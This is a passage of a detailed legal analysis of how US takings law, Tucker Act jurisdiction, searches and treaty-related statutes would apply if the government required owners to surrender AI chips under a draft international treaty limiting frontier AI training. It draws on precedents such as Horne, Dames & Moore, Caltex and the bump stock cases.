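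Owners could also argue that taking the chips restricts speech directly, much as seizing a printing press would. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether decisions about training a model count as protected editorial choices. Even if they do, the government would answer that the law regulates equipment for reasons unrelated to any message, and that courts allow such laws to burden speech incidentally if they serve an important interest and go no further than necessary. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, but that tax singled out the press. A limit on chips that applied equally to chatbots, drug research and weather forecasting would be easier to defend. An exemption based on what a model could output would weaken that defense.

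### Searches

Inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone could collect them, and the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to enter private business premises without consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court applied that rule to workplace safety inspections. But it made the warrants easy to get by letting an agency rely on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence that the particular business has broken the law.

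The government would take a risk by arguing that AI is so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court listed only four industries it had treated this way, including liquor sales and mining, and refused to add hotels.

Paying owners does not excuse an unlawful search, but a court would usually require officials to change how they inspect, not exempt the chips from surrender. The statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for a warrant when an owner refuses consent. A judge can normally issue one without hearing from the owner, so a similar provision in a chip law should cause little delay. Officials would also need consent or a warrant to enter a building and remove the chips.

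### Could the government send these claims to the Court of Federal Claims?

The government could try to keep all these objections out of the district courts by arguing that the owners are really asking for money. Two Supreme Court orders from 2025 strengthen that argument, though the Court issued both on emergency requests, without full briefing or oral argument.

In April 2025, the Supreme Court suspended a district judge's order in *Department of Education v. California* that required the government to keep paying education grants it had terminated. The Court thought the government would probably show that the Administrative Procedure Act did not let the judge order the payments, and that the claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims because the grants were contracts. The Regulatory Review's *Misframing the Trump-Era Appropriations Battles* calls this surprising, since lower courts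 had not considered most grants to be contracts under the Tucker Act.

In August, the Supreme Court split *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* between two courts. Researchers who wanted their terminated grants back had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, but the district court could still decide whether the agency's guidance on awarding grants was lawful. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with both parts of that ruling. She reasoned that striking down the guidance would not by itself restore any grant.

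Government lawyers could extend this to chips by arguing that an owner may challenge the surrender regulations in a district court, but that a dispute over a particular cluster is about its value and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. If judges accepted that, an owner could win a ruling against the regulations and still lose the chips.

Owners have a good argument that their case differs from the grant recipients'. The recipients wanted payment under an agreement with the government, whereas a chip owner has no agreement and wants to stop the government from taking its chips. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot grant that relief.

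Judges on the D.C. Circuit have disagreed over a similar distinction. The Environmental Protection Agency had moved $20 billion in climate grants into Citibank accounts in the recipients' names, and the Trump administration then told the bank to stop paying out. In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank*, two judges treated the case as a contract dispute for the Court of Federal Claims, but Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, seeing interference with money that the recipients already owned, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. The full court voted in December 2025 to rehear the case and heard argument on February 24, 2026, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Jurisdictional Puzzles Plague Cases About Grants* (2026). Pillard's reasoning applies more strongly to chip owners than to the grant recipients, because chip owners bought their hardware themselves.

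The owners therefore have the better argument on authority, hearings, searches and speech, but the government has the better argument when an owner is really complaining about price or has signed a contract. Under the draft treaty's voluntary programs, for instance, a university might agree to house its chips in a monitored facility. If the government later broke the agreement, the university would probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims under the 2025 orders.

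Owners with both kinds of claim may have trouble getting either court to act. After the government canceled Solar for All, a program of solar energy grants, recipients sued in both courts. The Environmental Law Institute reports that the government told the district court that the claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, then persuaded that court to wait for the district court. If the government did the same to chip owners, it would undermine its argument that they had an adequate remedy in the Court of Federal Claims.

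## Could the Tucker Act fail because the surrender carries out a treaty?

For most American owners, the Tucker Act probably would not fail for this reason, but Congress would be unwise to leave the question open. The government can use the Tucker Act to defeat an injunction only if the Court of Federal Claims can hear the owner's claim, and several laws keep certain claims out of that court. Under one of them, 28 U.S.C. § 1502, the court has no jurisdiction over claims against the United States "growing out of or dependent upon any treaty" unless another act of Congress provides otherwise.

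An owner asking for an injunction would argue that § 1502 bars the compensation claim from the Court of Federal Claims, and the government would have to argue that it doesn't. After the handover, each side would have a reason to argue the opposite.

### How directly must the claim depend on the treaty?

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1888 decision in *United States v. Weld*. During the Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other Confederate warships, which attacked Union merchant ships. Under the 1871 Treaty of Washington, arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million, and Congress set up a special court to divide the money among people who had suffered losses.

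Weld and the other claimants won a judgment of about $347,000 in that court, but the fund was too small to pay them in full. The Treasury increased the shortfall by first deducting $249,168 for the cost of the Geneva arbitration. The claimants sued in the Court of Claims for their share of the deduction, about $5,300. The government argued that the claim grew out of the treaty, because without the treaty there would have been no fund.

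Justice Lucius Lamar thought that link was "too remote". The law required "a direct and proximate connection between the treaty and the claim", meaning that the right itself had to come from the treaty. The claimants' right came from an 1886 act of Congress that specified what the Treasury should deduct from the fund. An insurance company had lost an earlier suit over the same Geneva money. Congress had excluded its claim from the fund, so it could rely only on the treaty, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the claim both grew out of the treaty and depended on it.

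A chip owner's right to payment would come from the Takings Clause. The treaty would explain why Congress passed the surrender law, but Lamar found that kind of background link too remote. In the 1970s, the U.S. Court of Claims considered whether § 1502 barred Hughes Aircraft's patent claim because of a defense agreement between the United States and Britain. The Supreme Court later cited the case in support of the narrow reading.

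The owner's claim would be more likely to fail if it relied on a promise in the treaty. The Federal Circuit has described a case in which the Court of Federal Claims refused to hear a worker's claims because they were based on the Panama Canal Treaty. Suppose the chip treaty contained a price schedule and the surrender law only told officials to follow it. An owner who sued for the scheduled price could lose under § 1502, although a claim for just compensation under the Constitution should survive. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the payment terms into the statute.

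### Iran's assets and a six-month deadline

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to § 1502 in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which it decided under pressure from an international deadline. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million for studying possible sites for a nuclear plant. After Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets in the United States. He let creditors obtain attachments, which are court orders that hold property as security for a debt, but the Treasury could revoke that permission at any time.

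Under an agreement of January 19, 1981, Iran released the hostages. In return, the United States promised to cancel the attachments, release the assets, and move Americans' claims from U.S. courts to a new international tribunal. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that if the United States did not act by July 19, Iran could consider it in breach.

Dames & Moore sued on April 28 to stop the government from carrying out the agreement. On May 28 the district judge dismissed the case but barred the government from transferring the assets the company had attached until an appeal was over. The Treasury had ordered banks to hand over Iranian deposits by noon on June 19. The Supreme Court voted on June 11 to take the case before the appeals court had ruled, heard argument on June 24 and ruled for the government on July 2, with 17 days to spare. Justice William Rehnquist wrote the opinion even though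 he had opposed both hearing the case and the fast schedule, according to the National Constitution Center's *Can the justices decide the Trump immigration case swiftly*.

The lawsuit took 65 days, which would fit within the draft chip treaty's 120 days. But Dames & Moore did not sue until 99 days after the agreement. If a chip owner waited as long, and the courts moved as fast, the ruling would come on Day 164. The judge also froze the transfer after deciding that the company had no case. A district judge who expected a chip owner to lose might do the same to preserve the owner's right to appeal.

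Both sides agreed that it was too early to decide whether moving the company's claim to the tribunal was a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court still decided whether the company could sue for compensation if it turned out to be one, because an owner must already have a reliable way to get paid when the taking happens. The government conceded at oral argument that § 1502 would not bar the suit. The Court wrote only "We agree" and cited *Weld*, *Hughes Aircraft* and another old case.

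That is good authority for chip owners, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody argued the other side. Justice John Paul Stevens would not have discussed jurisdiction because he considered a taking so unlikely. If government lawyers later tried to use § 1502 against chip owners, they would have to explain away both the Court's ruling and their predecessors' concession.

The company lost part of its takings claim. The Court explained in a footnote that the government did not have to pay for the attachments because they had been revocable from the start. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed. He thought that making the attachments revocable might itself have been a taking, and he wanted the Court of Claims to decide such questions case by case. He also wrote that the government must pay when it uses a few people's legal claims as "bargaining chips" to advance foreign policy.

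Congress could rely on the footnote to require a revocable license for owning chips, then claim that revoking the license took nothing. Powell's objection would be much stronger in that case, at least for chips bought before the license requirement existed. Dames & Moore never had an unconditional right to Iran's assets, but a company that buys a server owns it outright.

A treaty can also settle private claims against the United States itself. A compact with the Marshall Islands did so, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. A later section explains what happened to the people the compact was supposed to pay.

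### Foreign owners

Under 28 U.S.C. § 2502, foreigners can sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government in its courts. The courts have not required the foreign system to be identical to the American one. In *United States v. O'Keefe* (1870), the Supreme Court accepted Britain's "petition of right", even though a claimant needed the Crown's permission to use it.

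Many foreign companies would avoid the issue because they own their American data centers through American subsidiaries, which can sue as American companies. But if a foreign company owned a cluster directly and its home country did not meet the test, the company might have a constitutional right to payment but no court that could award it. That would be a strong basis for an injunction.

The Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). The government had requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships during the First World War. The Court of Claims refused to hear the company's suit because the United States did not recognize the Soviet government, so the company could not show that Americans had the same right to sue in Russia. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fifth Amendment protects foreigners from friendly countries and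 that the 1917 requisition law had promised compensation without making it depend on how other countries treated Americans.

A surrender law that promised payment to every owner would probably have the same effect. Congress could make sure of this by stating that § 2502 does not apply to claims for surrendered chips.

Officials might also try to collect foreign-owned chips without waiting for a surrender law. The emergency powers act that Carter used lets a president compel the transfer of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Dames & Moore* that the act does not let the president take title. The act would be of little use against clusters in which only Americans had an interest, but a foreign owner could lose possession of its chips under it, and the act has no clause to compensate that owner.

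### Suing in two courts

Timing matters for an owner who sues in both a district court and the Court of Federal Claims, because 28 U.S.C. § 1500 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the owner already has a suit about the same claim pending in another court. The bar also covers pending suits against anyone acting under the government's authority, so an owner could trigger it by suing the private company that received the chips.

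The Supreme Court read this rule broadly in *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011). The tribe had sued in a district court for an accounting of assets that the government managed for it, and the next day it sued for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The Court held, seven to one, that the second suit could not continue. It reasoned that two suits concern the same claim if they are based on substantially the same facts, even if one asks for an order and the other for money.

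A request to block a surrender and a claim for the value of the surrendered chips would usually rest on the same facts. Under a 1965 Court of Claims decision, which the Supreme Court did not overturn in *Tohono O'odham*, a plaintiff can avoid the problem by filing the money claim first. But that does little to help an owner trying to prevent a handover, because the owner normally has no claim to bring in the Court of Federal Claims until the government takes the chips.

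The owner can still sue for money after the district court case and any appeals end, but must do so within six years of the taking. The government would therefore argue that § 1500 only delays the claim. An owner short of cash could answer that a remedy is hardly adequate if the owner has to postpone it to challenge the legality of the taking.

In *Tohono O'odham*, the tribe was not asking to block a taking, so the decision does not settle whether that answer would work. Congress could end the argument by exempting chip claims from § 1500. The exemption would remove one reason for owners who want quick payment to stay out of the district courts, and it would lead to more duplicate litigation. Both drawbacks seem small compared with the risk of giving a judge another reason to issue an injunction.

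### Takings that Congress did not authorize

Owners can recover in the Court of Federal Claims only if the government authorized the taking. Justice Black therefore doubted in *Youngstown* that the steel companies could get paid for an unlawful seizure.

In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented every part of a building except the basement, then used the basement anyway. The owners wanted $6,000 a year. Congress appropriated $4,500 and specified that this was full compensation. The Supreme Court refused to award the difference, because officials could not commit the government to pay more than Congress had allowed. Ten years later, the Court held that an Army general had not made the government liable by taking a company's property, because Congress had given that power only to the secretary of war.

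If a judge applied these cases strictly, an owner could not sue the government for the value of chips that officials took by mistake. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, decided on August 7, 2024, the Federal Circuit took a more generous view of what counts as authorized.

The case began during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) temporarily barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who had not paid rent. In 2021 the Supreme Court found it "virtually certain" that the CDC had exceeded its authority. Other landlords sued for compensation. The government argued that the order could not be an authorized taking because the CDC had no power to issue it, and the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case.

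The Federal Circuit reversed, two to one. The majority relied heavily on Scalia's opinion in the Honduran ranch dispute, an opinion the full D.C. Circuit had rejected 40 years earlier. Like Scalia, it treated even an unlawful taking as authorized if officials were doing their normal duties and Congress had not explicitly prohibited what they did. Under this view, normal duties include trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress.

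It also discussed an 1888 Supreme Court case about a dam. Congress had let the secretary of war take the land shown in a survey, and a company alleged that he had taken land outside it. The Court held that the government would have to pay for that land too if he had honestly and reasonably thought the project needed it. Officials who collected a lab's ten H200s because the treaty covered them, even though the statute did not, would be in much the same position.

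The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* on June 6, 2025, by seven votes to three. Judge Timothy Dyk listed Supreme Court statements, spanning more than a century, that the government does not have to pay for unauthorized acts, including Brennan's footnote in the railroad case. Judge Raymond Chen thought the majority was right but called Dyk's reading reasonable, and he asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

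The Supreme Court did not review *Darby*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) asked for more time to seek review, until November 3, but let that deadline pass, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an account on the website of a landlords' trade association. The Court of Federal Claims must follow *Darby*, but the Supreme Court could still reject it in a later case. The government has a strong incentive to try again because the landlords' claims could, in Dyk's view, exceed $50 billion.

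Owners could still challenge an unlawful collection order despite *Darby*. Landlords got the eviction order set aside and can also seek compensation for the months it was in force. But the decision would weaken an owner's argument that no court could award money for the chips. Government lawyers would find it awkward to rely on *Darby* in an injunction hearing because they spent years arguing that it was wrong, and owners would quote those arguments against them.

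Congress has to word the limits in a surrender law carefully. If the law simply covered clusters above a certain size, officials who took a smaller one in good faith would probably make the government liable under *Darby*. If the law expressly prohibited them from taking smaller clusters, the same mistake might leave the owner with no claim for money. A spending limit could cause a similar problem if it prohibited officials from collecting more chips than Congress had appropriated money for. The safest solution would be to promise compensation for any chips that officials collected while claiming to act under the law, even if they exceeded it.

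### Damage by international inspectors

Under the draft treaty, some of the people inside American data centers would work for the Coalition Technical Body. If one of them broke a server, leaked a company's training methods or wrongly insisted on a shutdown, the owner might have nobody to sue. International inspectors usually have some immunity from local courts, and the Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States.

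In *Langenegger v. United States* (1985), the Federal Circuit considered when the United States has to pay for someone else's actions. El Salvador had taken the plaintiffs' coffee plantation in a land reform that they blamed on American pressure. The court held that the United States had to pay only if its involvement was direct and substantial, and that diplomatic pressure on another government was not enough.

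Chip owners would have a much better case, because an American law would require them to let the inspectors in. Their case would be stronger still if inspectors could only recommend actions and an American official had to issue each order, since each order would plainly be an act of the United States. That arrangement would not help owners if an inspector caused damage without an order.

### The chemical weapons law

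Congress faced several of these problems when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The convention lets inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants. The act's liability provision, 22 U.S.C. § 6713, is the closest existing model for a chip law, although Congress wrote it mainly to deal with lost trade secrets.

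The provision gives the Court of Federal Claims jurisdiction over takings by OPCW inspectors, as well as by American officials carrying out the act or the convention. It treats anything done "pursuant to or under the color of" either one as an action of the United States for a public purpose. The government may not raise sovereign immunity as a defense. A chip law with the same wording would deal with the obstacles as follows:

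| Obstacle | Effect of § 6713's wording |
|---|---|
| Claims that depend on a treaty (§ 1502) | Removes the obstacle, because an act of Congress now provides otherwise |
| Losses that inspectors cause | Makes the United States answerable for takings by inspectors |
| Officials who exceed their authority | Probably covers them if they claim to act under the law |
| Foreign owners (§ 2502) | Has no express exemption, though *Russian Volunteer Fleet* may help |
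| Suits pending in two courts (§ 1500) | Leaves the obstacle in place |

The sentence on jurisdiction may not cover officials who exceed their authority, because it applies only to actions "pursuant to" the act or the convention. The broader phrase, "under the color of", appears in the next sentence. The public-purpose wording also has limited force, since Congress cannot decide a constitutional question for the courts. It mainly stops the government from disowning what an inspector did.

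No reported decision appears to address a takings claim under § 6713, so nobody knows how judges would read it. The best-known case about the act, *Bond v. United States* (2014), concerned its criminal ban on chemical weapons.

Parts of the provision would work badly for chips. An owner must notify the government at least a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the court must pause any claim filed sooner. The year does not count toward the time limit for suing. During that year, the State Department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. That makes sense if a foreign inspector has stolen a formula and another country might pay for it, but little sense if American officials have collected a startup's chips under an American law. The startup would spend the year without its chips or a pending lawsuit, and could argue to a judge that its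 remedy was inadequate. Congress could limit the notice requirement to losses that inspectors cause.

The rule on evidence fits even less well. In any takings suit under the provision, the owner must first show that OPCW personnel revealed or took proprietary information without authorization. The government then has to disprove the claim, which would help an AI company whose secrets leaked during an inspection. But an owner who lost only hardware could not meet the first requirement if a court applied it literally.

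A neighboring section, § 6712, prohibits the government from requiring people to waive constitutional rights, for purposes related to the convention, to get a federal contract or benefit. Copying it would protect AI companies from pressure to give up takings claims, but could undermine the draft treaty's voluntary programs, because a government that buys chips or subsidizes their relocation will usually want the owner to agree not to sue for more.

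The most dangerous part to copy would be the section on recovering the money. Under § 6713, American policy is to recover everything the Treasury pays because of foreign inspectors. If a court holds the United States liable for a taking by an inspector, the government must sanction the inspector for at least ten years, including by blocking the inspector's assets. The government can suspend these sanctions if someone repays the full amount. Countries that knowingly help an inspector leak American business secrets face at least five years of sanctions, including an end to arms sales and a ban on their airlines landing in the United States, although the president can waive the sanctions on countries for national security.

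Section 6713 could require sanctions on an inspector who did nothing wrong. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a taking would normally mean that an inspection had gone badly. Under a chip treaty, an inspector could correctly require a data center to shut down, and a court could later decide that the owner deserved compensation. If Congress had copied § 6713 unchanged, the United States would then have to punish the inspector for enforcing a treaty it had joined. If the inspector were Chinese, Beijing might well treat the sanctions as a breach.

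## How much would owners be owed, and could it be nothing?

Owners could sue in the Court of Federal Claims and still receive nothing, because the court awards money only for a taking and some of a surrender law's demands might not count as one. Owners whose chips the government destroyed or kept would probably recover their market value. An owner who kept using relocated chips might recover much less, and a company whose data center stayed in place under monitoring might recover nothing. Even for a clear taking, the award could differ tenfold depending on whether the court used the chips' value from before or after the treaty made them less useful.

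### The raisin case

Owners would first cite the Supreme Court's second decision about the Hornes, the California raisin growers. To stabilize the market, a federal committee told growers to set aside 47 percent of their 2002–2003 crop for the government without payment, and 30 percent the next year. The Hornes turned away the trucks the government sent for the raisins. The government then fined them about $480,000, the market value of the raisins they withheld, plus just over $200,000 for disobeying.

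In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the family did not have to pay the fine, and eight of the nine justices agreed that the demand was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes a car, just as when it takes a home. He reasoned that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulations might make their property worthless, but do not expect the government to take it away. He acknowledged that a limit on raisin production might have cost growers just as much without being the same kind of taking. An owner's right to payment can therefore depend more on the form of the government's demand than on the size of the loss.

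If the government took title to chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them under *Horne*. The growers in that case had kept a right to any profit left over when the government sold their raisins. That profit was less than the cost of growing the raisins one year and nothing the next. Roberts said such payments count toward compensation but do not prevent a taking. A surrender law that gave owners a share of the income from renting out their chips would reduce what the government owed in the same way. Roberts also refused to count the general benefits of regulation as payment, so the government would have trouble paying owners less on the grounds that the law protects them from superintelligence.

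Required destruction is almost as clearly a physical taking, although officials might never touch the chips if the law told owners to destroy the chips themselves. The government has argued that such an order is not a physical taking. Judge Loren Smith rejected that argument in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025), a case about banned gun parts, because the Hornes' raisins had never left their plant either and a formal demand backed by penalties was enough. The Federal Circuit has not yet ruled on the question. The chips that the draft treaty would destroy are mostly broken or surplus, so their market value would often be low.

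Relocation is harder to classify. The raisin growers lost the rights to possess, use and dispose of the crop. A university that had to move its cluster to a monitored facility would lose possession and need approval to sell it, but could still run its programs remotely. Government lawyers might compare this to a rule requiring owners of explosives to keep them in approved storage.

The university could answer with *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government took a coal mine when it temporarily seized and operated it in 1943 to avert a nationwide strike, even though the company kept title. If officials or their contractors held the university's chips, a court would probably find a taking too. The university's case would be weaker if the law let it choose among several private facilities and move its chips from one to another.

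Monitoring in place interferes least with possession, but it could still involve a physical intrusion. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a New York law requiring landlords to accept cable television equipment on their buildings was a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it reached the same result for a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Cameras bolted to a data center's walls resemble the cable equipment, and resident inspectors would stay much longer than the organizers did.

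The government would reply that ordinary health and safety inspections are still not takings under *Cedar Point*. Even if the government lost, it might owe very little for the space its cameras occupied, since New York's standard payment to landlords for cable equipment was one dollar. A company would lose far more if inspectors ordered it to switch off the chips, or if the treaty's ban on large training runs left it without enough work for them. To be compensated for those losses, the company would have to argue that the restrictions were takings too.

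### The gold mines

The main precedent against that argument comes from the Second World War. The United States was short of copper and of skilled miners to dig it. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to copper mines. Owners had seven days to stop developing new ore and 60 days to stop nearly everything else. The order lasted until June 30, 1945.

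The mine owners won in the Court of Claims. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the government had regulated the use of scarce resources and the owners' losses were incidental. The government had not occupied the mines, used them or made the owners sell any equipment. It had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if it lost.

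Justice John Marshall Harlan II, dissenting, objected that payment should not depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the premises, as they had at the coal mines. His objection has some force for AI chips, because a company whose servers must stay off is in much the same position whether the off switch is in its own building or a government one. But the majority based its distinction on physical control, and *Horne* has since made that distinction more important.

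An AI company could argue that the gold mine case is different because the restrictions there were brief. The Court stressed that those wartime restrictions were temporary, and they lasted less than three years, while the draft treaty might last for decades. If a permanent order left chips with no use, the owner could cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which requires payment when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. However, the Court warned in *Lucas* that owners of movable goods have less protection from regulation.

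The chips would usually keep some lawful use. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications, so a data center could still run existing models for customers. Its owner would therefore have to rely on the more flexible balancing test from *Monsanto*. A company that bought 100,000 chips to train a frontier model could prove a large loss and a real expectation of using them that way. The government would cite the danger to the public and note that the restriction applied to every developer. Owners have rarely won under this test, and a company with substantial income from permitted work would probably lose.

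### Destruction in wartime

The government has sometimes destroyed property without having to pay. In July 1898, during the war with Spain, General Nelson Miles had 66 buildings burned at Siboney, Cuba, because they might harbor yellow fever, which threatened American troops. The buildings belonged to the Juragua Iron Company, a Pennsylvania corporation. The Court of Claims valued them and their contents at $31,116.

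In *Juragua Iron Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court denied an American company compensation for its property in Cuba. Cuba was enemy territory, so even American-owned property there counted as enemy property. The Court distinguished earlier cases in which the government had to pay, on the grounds that those takings occurred in peacetime and Congress had authorized them. Takings under a chip surrender law would also meet both conditions.

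The oil companies in Manila had a better claim than Juragua, because the Philippines was American territory. After Japan invaded in December 1941, the Army notified the companies in writing that it was requisitioning their storage terminals. On December 31, as Japanese troops entered the city, engineers blew up the terminals. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

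In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), Chief Justice Vinson held that the government owed nothing more. He reasoned that the terminals had become a potential weapon for the enemy and that the Army had "destroyed, not appropriated" them. He also relied on an old common-law rule that officials who pull down houses to stop a fire need not pay the owners. Justices Douglas and Black dissented. Douglas thought that when one person's property is essential to a war effort, the public should bear the loss.

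The fire rule depends on imminent peril, which would make it hard to apply to chip owners even if the government regarded superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Congress would have debated the surrender law, and officials would have 120 days to carry it out. Most surrendered chips would also keep working in monitored facilities, whereas the Manila terminals were useless afterward. *Caltex* would be much more relevant if inspectors found a secret cluster during a prohibited training run and destroyed it to stop the run. The company's violation of the law would also weaken its claim.

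### The bump stock ban

The closest federal example of a peacetime order to give up a dangerous product is the ban on bump stocks. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to help the shooter fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) then reclassified bump stocks as machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986. Its rule of December 26, 2018 gave owners 90 days to destroy them or leave them at an ATF office. Anyone who kept one could be prosecuted, and the rule offered owners no payment.

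Owners sued for compensation and lost in 2019. The Court of Federal Claims relied on the police power doctrine, under which the government does not have to pay for contraband or harmful goods it removes to protect the public. Applied broadly, that doctrine would defeat most chip owners' claims, since protecting the public would be the whole purpose of a surrender law.

In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit affirmed the result but declined to endorse the doctrine. The Supreme Court has said that "public use" extends as far as the police power. The Federal Circuit reasoned that if a police power purpose excused the government from paying, it would then be hard to say which takings the Constitution required it to pay for. Judge Evan Wallach would have accepted the doctrine anyway, because he thought the majority's approach might give too much protection to dangerous weapons.

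The majority held instead that the owners had never had a full right to keep their bump stocks. The 1986 machine gun ban predated the devices and defined a machine gun by how it physically worked. For the purposes of their suit, the owners accepted that the ATF had read the ban correctly, and on that reading the ban had limited their title from the day they bought the devices. The ATF had sent ten letters between 2008 and 2017 saying that various bump stocks were legal, but it had warned in its handbook that it could correct such rulings. The Federal Circuit ruled against the company The Modern Sportsman on the same day and for the same reasons, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions Orders October 1 2021* (2021).

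This reasoning would not defeat a claim for chips that an owner already holds when Congress passes a surrender law. No federal statute banned private clusters of more than 16 H100s when today's owners bought theirs. But Congress could strengthen its position against later buyers by banning such clusters well before it collected any chips. The ban would have to be specific, because the Federal Circuit distinguished broad laws that only authorize an agency to regulate in the future, so a general AI safety act would probably not be enough.

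Buyers could cite *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), in which the Supreme Court refused to bar a landowner's claim just because he acquired the land after the restriction took effect. But *Palazzolo* concerned limits on building, and a person who buys something the law already forbids anyone to possess has a much weaker claim.

### What owners could recover after *Cargill*

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the ATF had misread the machine gun ban, which does not cover bump stocks, and struck down the rule. That removed the assumption behind *McCutchen*, and three months later the Court of Federal Claims reopened the *Modern Sportsman* case. Smith let the takings claim go ahead in May 2025. By then the government had withdrawn its police power defense, so no court has yet decided whether the defense would work for a valid act of Congress.

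In June 2026, Smith allowed further claims in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026) by Slide Fire, the company that had controlled the American bump stock market. Slide Fire says it had to destroy more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, an alleged loss of about $30 million to $102 million. The low end is comparable to the value of a fair-sized AI cluster.

Smith also let the company seek the cost of destroying the devices. An ATF agent had allegedly said that the agency would not take them and would only supervise, so the company's spending saved the government the same amount. This was a claim for an illegal exaction, which is money that the government made someone pay in violation of the law. Chip owners could not use such a claim to recover moving or disposal costs under a valid surrender law, because the demand would be legal. To cover those costs, Congress would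 have to provide for them in the statute.

The court first had to decide whether Slide Fire or RW Arms owned 73,000 bump stocks that both companies claimed. Slide Fire had sent them to RW Arms, a dealer, to sell before the deadline. In March 2026, seven years after the owners sued, Smith ruled that Slide Fire had kept title. Disputes like this could be common with chips, because one company may own them, another may operate them and a lender may have financed them. A surrender law could require all three to identify their interests when they registered a cluster.

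In *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let a bump stock takings claim proceed but dismissed a claim that the government had illegally exacted the devices themselves. No owner has received money from any of these rulings. RW Arms appealed the ruling on title, but Judge Sharon Prost dismissed the appeal on August 27 because the case was not finished, in an order in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026). The rulings also do not bind other courts. *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026), a post on a takings law blog, notes that a federal district court has found no taking in a state's ban on bump stocks.

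When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it let people keep the ones they already owned, partly to avoid a large compensation bill, according to Smith. Congress therefore seems to have expected that it would owe owners compensation if it took their guns. A chip surrender law could not save money that way, because the draft treaty covers existing clusters as well as new ones.

### Why a doubtful claim can still prevent an injunction

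Bump stock owners also tried to stop the ban before they had to comply. In February 2019 a federal judge in Washington refused a preliminary injunction without deciding whether the government owed them anything, as JURIST's *Federal judge rejects challenge to bump stock ban* (2019) reported. The judge didn't need to decide that because nobody had shown that a Tucker Act suit would be inadequate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in April, after the compliance deadline had passed, in *Guedes v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2019).

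In *Doe v. Trump* (2020), an owner in Illinois argued instead that if he destroyed his devices, he would lose the evidence for his compensation claim. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois thought a takings claim did not belong in a request for a preliminary injunction. Chip owners would have even less reason to worry about evidence, because the treaty's register would record what they surrendered.

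The government can consistently defeat an injunction by telling owners to sue for money, then defeat the suit by denying that it took anything, though this may seem unfair. The Takings Clause forbids only takings without compensation. If the Court of Federal Claims finds a taking, the owner gets paid. Otherwise, the clause gave the owner no right to payment, and an earlier injunction would have protected a right that did not exist. A district judge therefore needs to know only that the other court can hear the claim and award compensation for any taking it finds. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court likewise confirmed that the company could sue but left open whether there had been a taking.

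This reasoning fails if the Court of Federal Claims has no power to hear the case, so gaps in its jurisdiction would help owners much more than weaknesses in their claims.

It also gives owners little protection from an unlawful order. The bump stock owners who lost in 2021 had to accept, under the Federal Circuit's rules for takings suits, that the ATF's rule was valid. By the time the Supreme Court struck the rule down, they had already destroyed their property. A chip owner with good reason to think an order exceeds the statute should ask the district court for an injunction on that ground, because an argument about payment will probably not stop the handover.

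### What counts toward the price

Fair market value is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. For chips, that means the price of used hardware in similar condition, which may be well below what the owner paid. If payment came five years late, simple interest at 4 percent would add $6.4 million to an award of $32 million.

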